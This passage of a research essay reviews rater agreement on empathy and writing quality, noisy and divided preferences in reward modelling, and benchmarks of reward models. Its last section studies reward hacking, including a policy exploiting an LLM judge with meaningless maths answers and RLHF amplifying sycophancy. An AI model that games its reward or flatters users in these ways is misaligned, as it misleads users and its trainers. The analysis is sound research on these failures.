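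The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main results use Gemini. Its prompt contained guidance on empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. Three of the datasets already had crowd ratings, and the team collected new ones for Lend an Ear. The table shows the quadratically weighted kappas for the Lend an Ear questions. The crowd and Gemini columns show agreement with the median of the three experts' scores.

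| To what extent did the supporter… | The three pairs of experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift the focus to themselves? | 0.82, 0.52, 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| give unsolicited advice? | 0.70, 0.69, 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| ask questions and encourage elaboration? | 0.69, 0.73, 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.47, 0.43, 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
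| validate the partner's emotions? | 0.25, 0.58, 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| dismiss the partner's emotions? | 0.35, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The study's first question, "Self-Oriented", is almost the same as the first question in the codebook for non-egoic tone. Its median among the experts was 0.70, the highest of the six questions. This suggests that informed people can recognise self-centredness in a text with little preparation.

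The question covers only part of non-egoic tone. A supporter can display credentials, defend a mistake or claim special insight, and the question would catch these only when they also shifted the focus to the supporter. The supporters were human, and people tend to take over a conversation by telling a similar story of their own. A language model can do it in other ways, such as saying how honoured it feels. The figures come from 50 conversations and vary widely between pairs of experts.

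Some self-reference is also welcome. One Reddit post in the study was by someone who felt nothing when a grandfather died. The reply began "Same" and described the writer's own numbness after a similar death and how the grief came later. Almost all of it is about the writer, and it may have been exactly what the other person needed to hear. Nobody scored that reply for self-orientation, because the EPITOME questions don't include it, but a codebook for tone would need a rule for such cases. Under the one sketched earlier, raters would score the reply 0 if the story helps the reader, and they could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

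### Visible acts and guesses about feelings

Kumar and colleagues found that the experts agreed best on questions about something visible in the text. Median agreement was 0.76 for EPITOME's question about exploring the other person's feelings and 0.77 for a question about practical advice in Perceived Empathy. Agreement was lower when they had to judge the speaker's intentions or the listener's emotional state. EPITOME's question about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings had a median of 0.29.

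This supports asking about the text instead of the speaker's motives, but one result doesn't fit. Perceived Empathy asks raters how much effort the supporter put into the reply. Nobody can see effort, yet the three pairs of experts reached agreement scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.78. They may have agreed because they all guessed effort from the same visible cue, such as the length of the reply, like the raters who mistook length for depth.

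The question about dismissing emotions also matters for tone, because condescending replies often dismiss the reader's emotions. The experts agreed moderately with one another, but Gemini barely agreed with them. In a supplementary comparison, none of the three models scored above 0.14 with either of two prompt styles. A developer who used one of these models to penalise condescension might be rewarding replies almost at random. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but someone would have to test them.

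### How close the models came to the experts

Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The two sets of kappas had a correlation of 0.67 across the questions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models approach the reliability of experts and tend to be reliable on the same questions as experts.

The two medians aren't quite comparable, however. The experts' figure measures how well one person agrees with another, while Gemini's measures how well it agrees with the median of three people, which is less noisy. If single experts agree with each other at 0.58, the reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the average of the other three at roughly 0.68. Gemini's 0.60 is good, but lower than we would expect from an expert.

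For self-orientation, Gemini's kappa is 0.69 in the main results but 0.53 in the supplement, with the same style of prompt. The other results for that question, across the three models and two ways of prompting, range from 0.30 to 0.52. It is safer to expect a kappa nearer 0.5 than 0.7 from a model of that generation.

Many studies of LLM judges report an accuracy measure instead, commonly the F1 score, which combines how many of the judge's labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. Kumar and colleagues show that F1 can be misleading for subjective scales. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME, which has three points, and only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. Yet their mean kappa was higher on Perceived Empathy (0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46). F1 counts a score that is one point off as wrong, and a longer scale has more ways to be one point off. Collapsing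 the scale to yes and no doesn't solve the problem, because F1 then depends on where the scale is cut. For one question, the F1 between an expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut.

### What the crowd saw

The crowdworkers' median kappa with the experts was 0.33, much lower than Gemini's. They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give supporters credit for meaning well.

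Generosity alone might not harm a reward much, because a crowdworker who adds a point to every reply lowers weighted kappa but still prefers the same replies. More seriously, in 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the partner's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, and the other three took it for validation, encouragement to say more and a sign of understanding.

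Averaging the crowd's ratings didn't close the gap, as you would expect if crowdworkers share a way of reading that differs from the experts'. Kumar and colleagues add that training doesn't close it either, because the EPITOME raters had up to an hour of training and still fell short. That conclusion seems too strong, since D'Alonzo's students spent 40 hours on their codebook. The trained EPITOME raters also had the highest median agreement with the experts of any of the four crowds, at 0.51, even though only one of them rated each conversation. On the question about warmth, their agreement with the experts' median was 0.70, while the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. The datasets differ in other ways, so these results don't prove that training works, but they aren't evidence that it fails.

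### One impression, many scores

A rater who likes a reply may give it higher scores on every question. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it can make a nine-question rubric measure little more than the rater's overall impression.

Kumar and colleagues tested for overlap between questions with the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the answers to the other questions predict the answer to a given one. A value of 10 means that the other answers account for 90% of the variation in that answer. The experts' scores exceeded 10 on all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and on eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy. The researchers attribute this to questions that overlap in meaning, which is surely part of the explanation for "understood", "validated" and "seen". Overlapping meaning is a weaker explanation for Empathetic Dialogues, where the questions concern empathy,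 relevance and fluent language. The statistic can't distinguish overlapping meaning from a halo, which would produce the same pattern.

In either case, adding up such scores counts one impression several times. A total over nine overlapping questions may be very reliable, but a developer can't use it to find out what the model is doing wrong. One precaution is to have raters answer one question for every reply before starting the next, or to give different questions to different people. If the scores for "displays credentials" and "talks down" still rise and fall together, the replies probably combine the two faults.

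### The person who received the reply

In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their troubles also rated the replies they got. On the six questions where the comparison was possible, crowd raters agreed with those people more closely than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

The experts agreed fairly well with one another on these questions but hardly agreed with the people the replies were for. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding from this that crowdworkers are better judges. Support-seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to mark down somebody who tried to help, and crowdworkers also scored generously. Two generous groups will have a higher weighted kappa than a generous group and a strict one, even if neither generous group can tell which replies helped most. Comparing how each group ranked the replies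 would be more informative.

Even with that reservation, an agreement of 0.11 is a concern for anyone who plans to use experts as the standard for tone. Experts in empathic communication have a theory of good support and, for example, consider unsolicited advice a fault, but some people want advice. A reward built on expert ratings would train the model to follow that theory, and the support-seekers' ratings give little reason to think people would feel better supported.

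### Originality, coherence, collaboration and human-like cues

Several recent projects have measured how well raters agree on originality, coherence and literary craft, which are related to depth but less studied than empathy. The results vary widely.

Agreement was at the low end in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), in which three volunteers rated 100 stories by language models on five-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for craft, 0.21 for effectiveness in the genre, 0.20 for structure, 0.08 for characterisation and 0.04 for originality. The raters shared a rubric but had no codebook of the kind researchers train people to use. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take 14 such raters to measure craft with a reliability of 0.80, and more than 100 for originality.

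Ratings this noisy can still be useful when averaged over many stories, because the noise largely cancels. The study compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories they wrote as the instructions arrived bit by bit. Over 50 pairs, the average human score for structure was 0.53 points higher with complete instructions (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74). A developer could use such raters to compare two versions of a model, even though the raters' individual scores would make a poor training signal.

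In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), by Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, two annotators agreed far more closely on the same quality. They rated 100 short literary texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5. The ICC for originality was 0.67 on the human texts and 0.70 on the model's, and for elaboration it was 0.69 on both. Agreement on fluency and flexibility was much lower for the human texts (0.42 and 0.45) than for the model's (0.78 and 0.76).

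Several differences could explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.70. The Persian texts were very short, often a single sentence, and the annotators held calibration meetings first. They also scored each quality through three narrower questions. For originality, one question was whether the text contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. Two people can easily agree on whether a sentence contains a metaphor, which must have helped. But a cliché can also contain a metaphor, so part of the agreement on originality may be agreement on the presence of literary devices, which a model can add to any sentence.

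Student essays fall in between. In Baumartz and colleagues' data, alpha for coherence ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 across the four topics, although the raters had trained together and used the same scale. Even for whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, which sounds factual, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.54. A codebook that works for one kind of message may therefore fail on another, so developers should test it on several kinds.

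The total score was more reliable than most of its parts, with an alpha between 0.58 and 0.71. One reason is that adding up questions cancels noise, much as adding raters does. Another is that an answer judged not to be a serious attempt automatically got the lowest mark on every other question.

Agreement varied most in Xie and colleagues' ratings of collaboration, where alpha ran from 0.73 for conflict to 0.11 for context and −0.09 for how well the members' working styles suited each other. The negative value means the raters agreed slightly less than chance would predict. With ten discussions and two or three raters for each, the individual figures are uncertain. The order is plausible, though, because raters can point to the moment when a group handles a disagreement but have to infer compatibility from the whole conversation.

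Adding a language model as an extra rater left the overall alpha in that study almost unchanged, at 0.64. Baumartz and colleagues likewise found that, on 91 of 103 questions, a model could replace a human rater without lowering agreement. For each topic, they used the best of roughly 50 or more combinations of model and prompt, which inflates the result. They point out that maintaining a group's agreement doesn't show that the ratings are valid.

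In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied cues that are closer to tone. They used LLM judges to look for 14 behaviours that encourage people to see a chatbot as a person, such as claiming to have emotions, a personal history or a body. To check the judges, they had 37 professional raters label 924 exchanges, with three yes-or-no ratings for each. They deliberately included more of the rarer behaviours. The judges agreed with the human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and sometimes better.

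Their judges had to take each message at face value and infer nothing beyond what it explicitly stated. This rule probably makes ratings more consistent, but it would make an indirect boast, such as the one in reply C about the fig, hard to catch. The fourteenth behaviour was the use of first-person pronouns, which a program counted without judges. The count is perfectly repeatable, but pronouns are a poor guide to egoic tone, as the three fig replies showed.

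The number of replies a developer needs for such a check depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, used language models to assess the creativity of 21,318 projects from programming competitions, and compared the models with human judges on 30 of them. A sample of 30 is enough to reveal very poor agreement, but it gives only a rough estimate. If two raters mark 30 replies yes or no, with the answers evenly balanced, and reach a kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 300 replies, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.6. Measuring agreement on rare faults would require more replies.

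## Training a reward model on ratings that disagree

Even after a developer rewrites the anchors and retrains the raters, the raters will still disagree about some replies, and the developer has to turn those ratings into a reward anyway. The effect on the reward depends on the cause of the disagreement. Occasional slips weaken the training signal, and more data can largely make up for that, but it won't remove habits that raters share or real differences in taste.

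### How many choices are mistakes

Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better, and that every rater picks it with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs, which gives a *p* of about 0.755. Roughly one choice in four would then be a mistake. Three raters who vote do better, because the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

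$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.85$$

The two groups may not have been equally accurate. If the researchers never made a mistake, the crowdworkers must have been wrong on 37% of pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a slightly higher error rate, 39%, for the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic published from this work.

Estimates like these affect how we should interpret a reward model's errors. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. In 26% of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. They call this "alignment resistance", which suggests that the model failed to learn. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that always scored the better reply higher would disagree with a quarter of the labels.

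Revel and colleagues partly blame ambiguous pairs. They also had GPT-4 label the data. When GPT-4 preferred one response, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. When both models disagree with a human label, the label may be wrong, or the models may share a bias.

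### What slips do to the scores

Slips also make strong preferences look weak. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer the plain reply about the promotion to the tapestry reply, and that raters slip on 24.5% of their choices. The plain reply then wins if someone who prefers it chooses correctly, or if someone who prefers the tapestry reply slips:

$$0.9 \times 0.755 + 0.1 \times 0.245 \approx 0.70$$

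In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.9. This is pessimistic because it treats all the disagreement in Anthropic's ratings as rating errors, and some of it probably came from differences in taste.

Slips of this kind move every preference towards 50% but don't reverse it. A 60% preference becomes 55%, so the better-liked reply still comes out ahead if there are enough ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. A random choice between two replies is right half the time, so when half the labels were random, about a quarter were wrong, which is close to our estimate for Anthropic.

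Safety questions held up well even under heavy noise, probably because the right answer was clearer. Tone may hold up less well.

For scores on a scale, the equivalent result is the attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here *r_true* is the correlation between two qualities, *R_x* and *R_y* are the reliabilities of the scores that measure them, and *r_observed* is the correlation between those scores. So a score's correlation with the quality it measures can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If one rater's reliability is 0.4, the limit is 0.63 for that rater and 0.89 for the average of six such raters. Singh and colleagues' volunteers had an alpha of only 0.04 for originality, which would put the limit for one volunteer at 0.2.

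A reward model can be more accurate than the individual raters it learned from, because training averages out their random errors over thousands of replies. But when the model is tested against a single rater, that rater's errors make it look worse than it is. Even a perfect reward model would correlate at only 0.63 with the scores of a rater whose reliability is 0.4. If a developer measures a correlation of 0.5 with such a rater, dividing by 0.63 gives an estimated correlation of 0.79 without the rater's noise.

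The formula treats whatever the raters have in common as the true quality. In the earlier example, depth accounted for 25% of the variation in a rater's scores and a shared liking for length accounted for another 15%. The formula gives a limit of 0.63, but that rater's scores correlate with depth at only 0.5. Even the average score of an infinitely large panel would correlate with depth at only 0.79.

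### Errors that raters share

Averaging ratings doesn't remove a preference for length that raters share, and majority voting amplifies it, even though voting corrects independent errors. Suppose two replies are equally deep, but 60% of raters choose the longer one. The longer reply then wins about 65% of majority votes with three raters and 75% with eleven. With eleven raters, the gap between the replies' Bradley–Terry scores rises from 0.4 to 1.1.

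Mistakes also cluster on certain pairs. *Optimal Transport* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. If half of the pairs were so close that raters could only guess, raters would have to be right about 86% of the time on the other half to reach 63% agreement overall. Taking the majority of three raters would then raise accuracy to 95% on the clear pairs but leave it at 50% on the close ones. Overall accuracy would be 72%, compared with 85% if mistakes were spread evenly.

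Working conditions may create shared errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in raters' states during annotation distort their choices in ways that persist through training. For example, if raters all start to skim late in a long shift, a modest opening line could sway them more than it should. The paper offers a way to audit for such effects but doesn't prove that they occur.

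Removing a few careless annotators probably wouldn't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently annotators judged similar items in the PluriHarms dataset. Most were more consistent than chance, and inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

### Why people split over the same replies

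So far we've assumed that one reply in each pair is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how often that is true. They obtained the individual ratings for two datasets that had previously included only combined ratings: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After setting aside pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters favoured opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

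The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several.

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
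| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals (four separate causes) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters split between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. Another user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" and got two replies with different nonsense words. It's hard to say what would count as a rater's mistake in that case.

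Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, because style or an unclear request played a part in over 75% of them. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies. A rater who chose the 53-word answer may like short answers or may have been in a hurry. A developer could tell which by showing the same pairs to the same raters a week later. Raters should mostly repeat the choices that reflect their preferences, but not the ones they made by mistake.

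Their list has no category for self-centred or condescending replies, so it can't show how often people disagree about them. People seem likely to disagree about the remark about beginners in the reply about the fig.

### When one number can't show a split

Two replies get equal Bradley–Terry scores if nobody can tell them apart, but also if half the raters love one and half love the other. So even a perfectly trained Bradley–Terry reward model can't distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are evenly divided.

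Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict five-point helpfulness scores after combining the raters' scores. Its predictions for the two replies in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. When raters strongly favoured opposite replies, the difference was 1.34, so the model treated strong disagreement much like agreement on a winner. Training on each rater's label separately didn't solve the problem, and two large published reward models also couldn't identify the pairs that divided raters.

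LLM judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about which of two refusals was better, the judge preferred one that criticised the user's request or morals over one that didn't in 65% of cases, and preferred the uncritical one in 25%. A plain statement that the model couldn't help lost 71% of the time. The critical refusals may have won because they had more content, but anyone who uses such a judge to discourage condescension should check whether it favours them.

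The judge also scored replies lower when they asked what an unclear request meant (6.9 out of 10, on average) than when they answered several possible meanings (8.5). The plain reply about the promotion asks a question, so it might lose points for the same reason.

### Predicting a spread of ratings

One alternative is to predict how much the ratings will vary as well as how high they will be. Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model describes the ratings of a reply by a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The difference between the ratings of replies *A* and *B* then follows its own bell curve:

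$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation *ρ* accounts for a person's tendency to rate similar replies alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

For example, two replies might have equal means and a *ρ* of zero. If both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 76% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, it predicts that 19% will call a tie and 47% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two replies. The Bradley–Terry formula would give a gap of zero in both cases.

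Another version predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5, and flags a reply as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The table compares these models with a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority choices. Detection is the chance that a model ranks a random pair that raters split on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
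|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Share giving each score | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread did not reduce the mean-variance model's accuracy. But a detection rate of 0.65 is modest, and a developer who removed every pair the model flagged would also discard many good ones.

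Choices alone may not contain enough information to train such a model. The chance that *A* beats *B* depends on the difference in means relative to the spread, so doubling both doesn't change the probability of any choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels such as good, normal and bad. Zhang and colleagues' labels also recorded whether each preference was slight or strong, which helps determine the scale. An older mean-variance method that ignored preference strength and ties was only 53% accurate on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. This is another reason to collect some separate scores for tone alongside the choices.

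A bell curve has only one peak, so it describes a polarised group badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses reward models that can predict a distribution of any shape, and their predictions had several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains LLM judges to predict the whole range of human verdicts.

The developer still has to give the policy a single reward for each reply. Suppose five people rate one reply 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 for respectfulness, and all give another reply a 4. The first has the higher average, 4.2, although one of the five found it insulting. If the developer subtracts half the standard deviation from each average, the first reply's score falls to 3.4 and the second reply wins. Neither rule is neutral, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the pooling method determines which interpretations the model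 learns about. It also cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

Dropping pairs that raters disagree on is simpler, but it gives the reward model little training on such cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per example and found that scores from reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating much less closely when people disagreed. The paper suggests this may be because developers train these models mainly on examples with high agreement. Part of the drop would happen anyway, because an average of scattered ratings is less precise.

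### A benchmark for taste in writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests how well reward models recognise the better written of two texts when neither contains an obvious error. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from product reviews to poetry. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated screen removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the request.

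Eleven annotators then trained for eight hours and scored texts from 0 to 3. A text scored 3 if it was original enough to publish and 2 if it was competent but predictable, so the scale comes close to measuring depth as well as style. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference.

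The study tested scalar reward models, reasoning reward models and LLM judges. Scalar reward models give each text a number directly, while reasoning reward models write out an analysis before their verdict. The LLM judges had to pick the better text for creativity, style and emotional effect.

| Type of model | Number tested | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
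| LLM judges | 14 | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 56.8%, 62.5%, 81.8% | 50.3%, 62.6%, 73.3% |

The headline result compares averages of 52.7% for scalar reward models and 53.9% for LLM judges, both barely better than chance, with 81.8% for reasoning reward models. The 81.8% is one model's score in one language, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages. Two of them have the same number of parameters, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. The best LLM judge, which had no special training for the task, beat the two weaker reasoning models in English. Writing out an analysis before judging may help, but something else about the best model must matter a great deal.

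The results table probably contains a mistake, because it lists identical English results for two scalar models in all eight genres, although their Chinese results differ. One of the two, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure at poetry isn't surprising. Leaving it out raises the scalar average only to 53.6%, so a mistake in the table wouldn't explain why scalar models generally do poorly. But one scalar model reached 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck.

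Ying and colleagues also call the models' swings between genres catastrophic, because one model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Those percentages are 2 and 9 out of 11, which suggests that the category contains only about 11 pairs. A model guessing at random on 11 pairs would get between 2 and 9 right about 99% of the time.

The benchmark's claim to control for length is also doubtful. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts raise the first average, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. The lengths of the preferred texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones. It would be useful to check how often picking the longer text gives the right answer. If it often does, some of the 81.8% could reflect length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since reused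 263 of the pairs and also describes them as "length-matched".

The agreement filter excludes little except ties, because whenever three people each pick a winner, at least two must agree. The minimum score difference is stricter and removes the closest pairs. The benchmark therefore tests fairly clear differences in quality, yet scalar reward models still did badly. Noisy labels don't fully explain this, since one model matched more than 80% of the labels in English. The benchmark can't show how models handle texts that careful readers disagree about, because it excludes most of them.

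A separate experiment also found reasoning reward models more accurate than scalar ones. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained both types from the same three sizes of base model and tested them on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged. The scalar models were right on 51.8% to 54.1% of pairs and the reasoning models on 64.5% to 68.3%. Two general LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 60% and 62%.

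In HelpSteer2-Preference, by contrast, learning to write a justification lowered accuracy slightly. That model imitated annotators' justifications, whereas Li and colleagues' models imitated analyses by Gemini and then went through a second stage that rewarded them for reaching the right verdict, whatever analysis led there. The second stage added about five to six points. The difference in tests also matters, because HelpSteer2-Preference covered general quality, where many pairs contain a plain error.

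If two screenwriters would agree on 70% of the pairs, each one's accuracy is about 82% by the formula for slips, so the best model, at 68%, would still have room to improve.

### Whose taste the model learns

Most people who use a model had no part in rating its training data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) translated prompts and replies from RewardBench into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and tested 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on average on the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the reply that gave out the PIN when the user asked, "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

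All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. But the translations followed fixed rules, so some of the penalty may be for unnatural sentences. On tweets and transcribed speech that people had translated into mainstream English, six models scored the translation higher and nine scored the original higher. Those texts had no prompts, so their scores are harder to interpret, but the evidence that the models generally penalise the dialect is weaker than the first result suggests.

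The models also rewarded replies in mainstream English to users who wrote in African American Language. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to answer everyone in the same formal register, which some users could find condescending, though the study did not survey users about this.

Revel and colleagues estimated how much various features added to their reward model's scores, and found that positive sentiment and eloquence raised them. Much of the preference for eloquence came from earlier training, since training on HH-RLHF reduced the bonus from 1.40 points to 0.81, on a scale of roughly 15 points. Replies that presented the assistant as human scored lower, so the tapestry reply would lose points for claiming to feel honoured.

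They then had another language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When a preferred reply became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong reply rose by 13%. The effect is small, and the model is small and old, but this bias towards positive wording would favour "What a gift your honesty is" over "I was wrong."

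Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations.

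To find out whether the starting model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 pairs mostly closed it, though a third starting model, Qwen, still differed from both even then. The gap between Llama and Gemma was still large in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the starting model.

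Valuing success over love is different from talking about yourself, and one-word answers reveal little about manner. Christian and colleagues also think preference training handles style and tone well, unlike deeper values. Still, a dataset for non-egoic tone would probably be far smaller than 100,000 pairs, since each careful label takes minutes. The starting model could then determine the scores in many cases that the ratings leave open. A developer can check for this by training two reward models on the same tone ratings from different starting models and comparing their scores on new replies. Replies on which the two models disagree are good ones to send back to the raters, because the existing ratings don't determine how to score them.

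## How a model raises a style score without the quality

Any reward model for tone or depth will score some replies wrongly, because the ratings it is trained on contain mistakes and don't settle many cases. These errors may do little harm while it scores ordinary replies. But training moves the policy's replies towards whatever scores well, including replies that the reward model scores too highly.

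### Why training finds cheap markers

A policy can exploit a reward model without understanding it, by producing a surface marker. This is a feature of wording or form that often accompanies a quality but can appear without it. The marker becomes more common during training if the policy already produces it sometimes and the reward model tends to reward it.

Suppose 10% of a policy's replies open with a modest phrase, and the reward model gives half of those an undeserved bonus. Then 50 replies in 1,000 earn a bonus for sounding modest. If 1% of replies contain a fresh idea and the reward model gives 60% of those a bonus, only 6 in 1,000 earn a bonus for depth. Early in training, the algorithm therefore reinforces the phrase about eight times as often as the idea.

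Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this principle on maths problems, where LLM judges sometimes accept a meaningless answer such as a lone bracket. For each kind of meaningless answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the answer it exploited first had the highest product. Ranking the answers by acceptance rate alone identified that answer in only 6 of the 12.

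All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The algorithm compares eight replies to the same problem. On a hard one, the only reply that gets any reward may be one that uses the trick, so the algorithm strongly reinforces it. The same could happen when rewarding depth. If none of the eight replies contains a fresh idea, the one that merely sounds deep may score highest.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the tricks to the policy's earlier training, because the policy almost never produced them by itself. Style markers probably don't need this step, since language models already write long answers, hedge and praise the user.

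How far a marker spreads depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief and analyses it in an idealised form of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If 20% of replies agree with the user's mistake and each scores one point more than the other replies, their share rises to 40% at *β* = 1 and 83% at *β* = 3.

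The average score can be misleading here. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies score one point less than the other replies, while the tenth is charming enough to score three points more. Agreeing replies then score lower on average. At *β* = 0.25 their share falls from 20% to 19%, but at *β* = 1 it rises to 37%, because strong optimisation favours the few replies with very high scores. A short trial run could therefore miss a problem that would appear in the full run.

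### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a score can rise while replies get worse. Let *q* be the quality of a reply and *c* the amount of some marker in it. The reward model gives them equal weight:

$$\text{score} = 0.5q + 0.5c$$

Adding either one takes effort, but the marker takes only a tenth as much:

$$\text{effort} = \frac{q^2}{2} + \frac{0.1c^2}{2}$$

Effort stands for whatever makes a change hard to learn, such as how far the policy has to move from its earlier behavior. Because of the squares, each extra unit takes more effort than the last.

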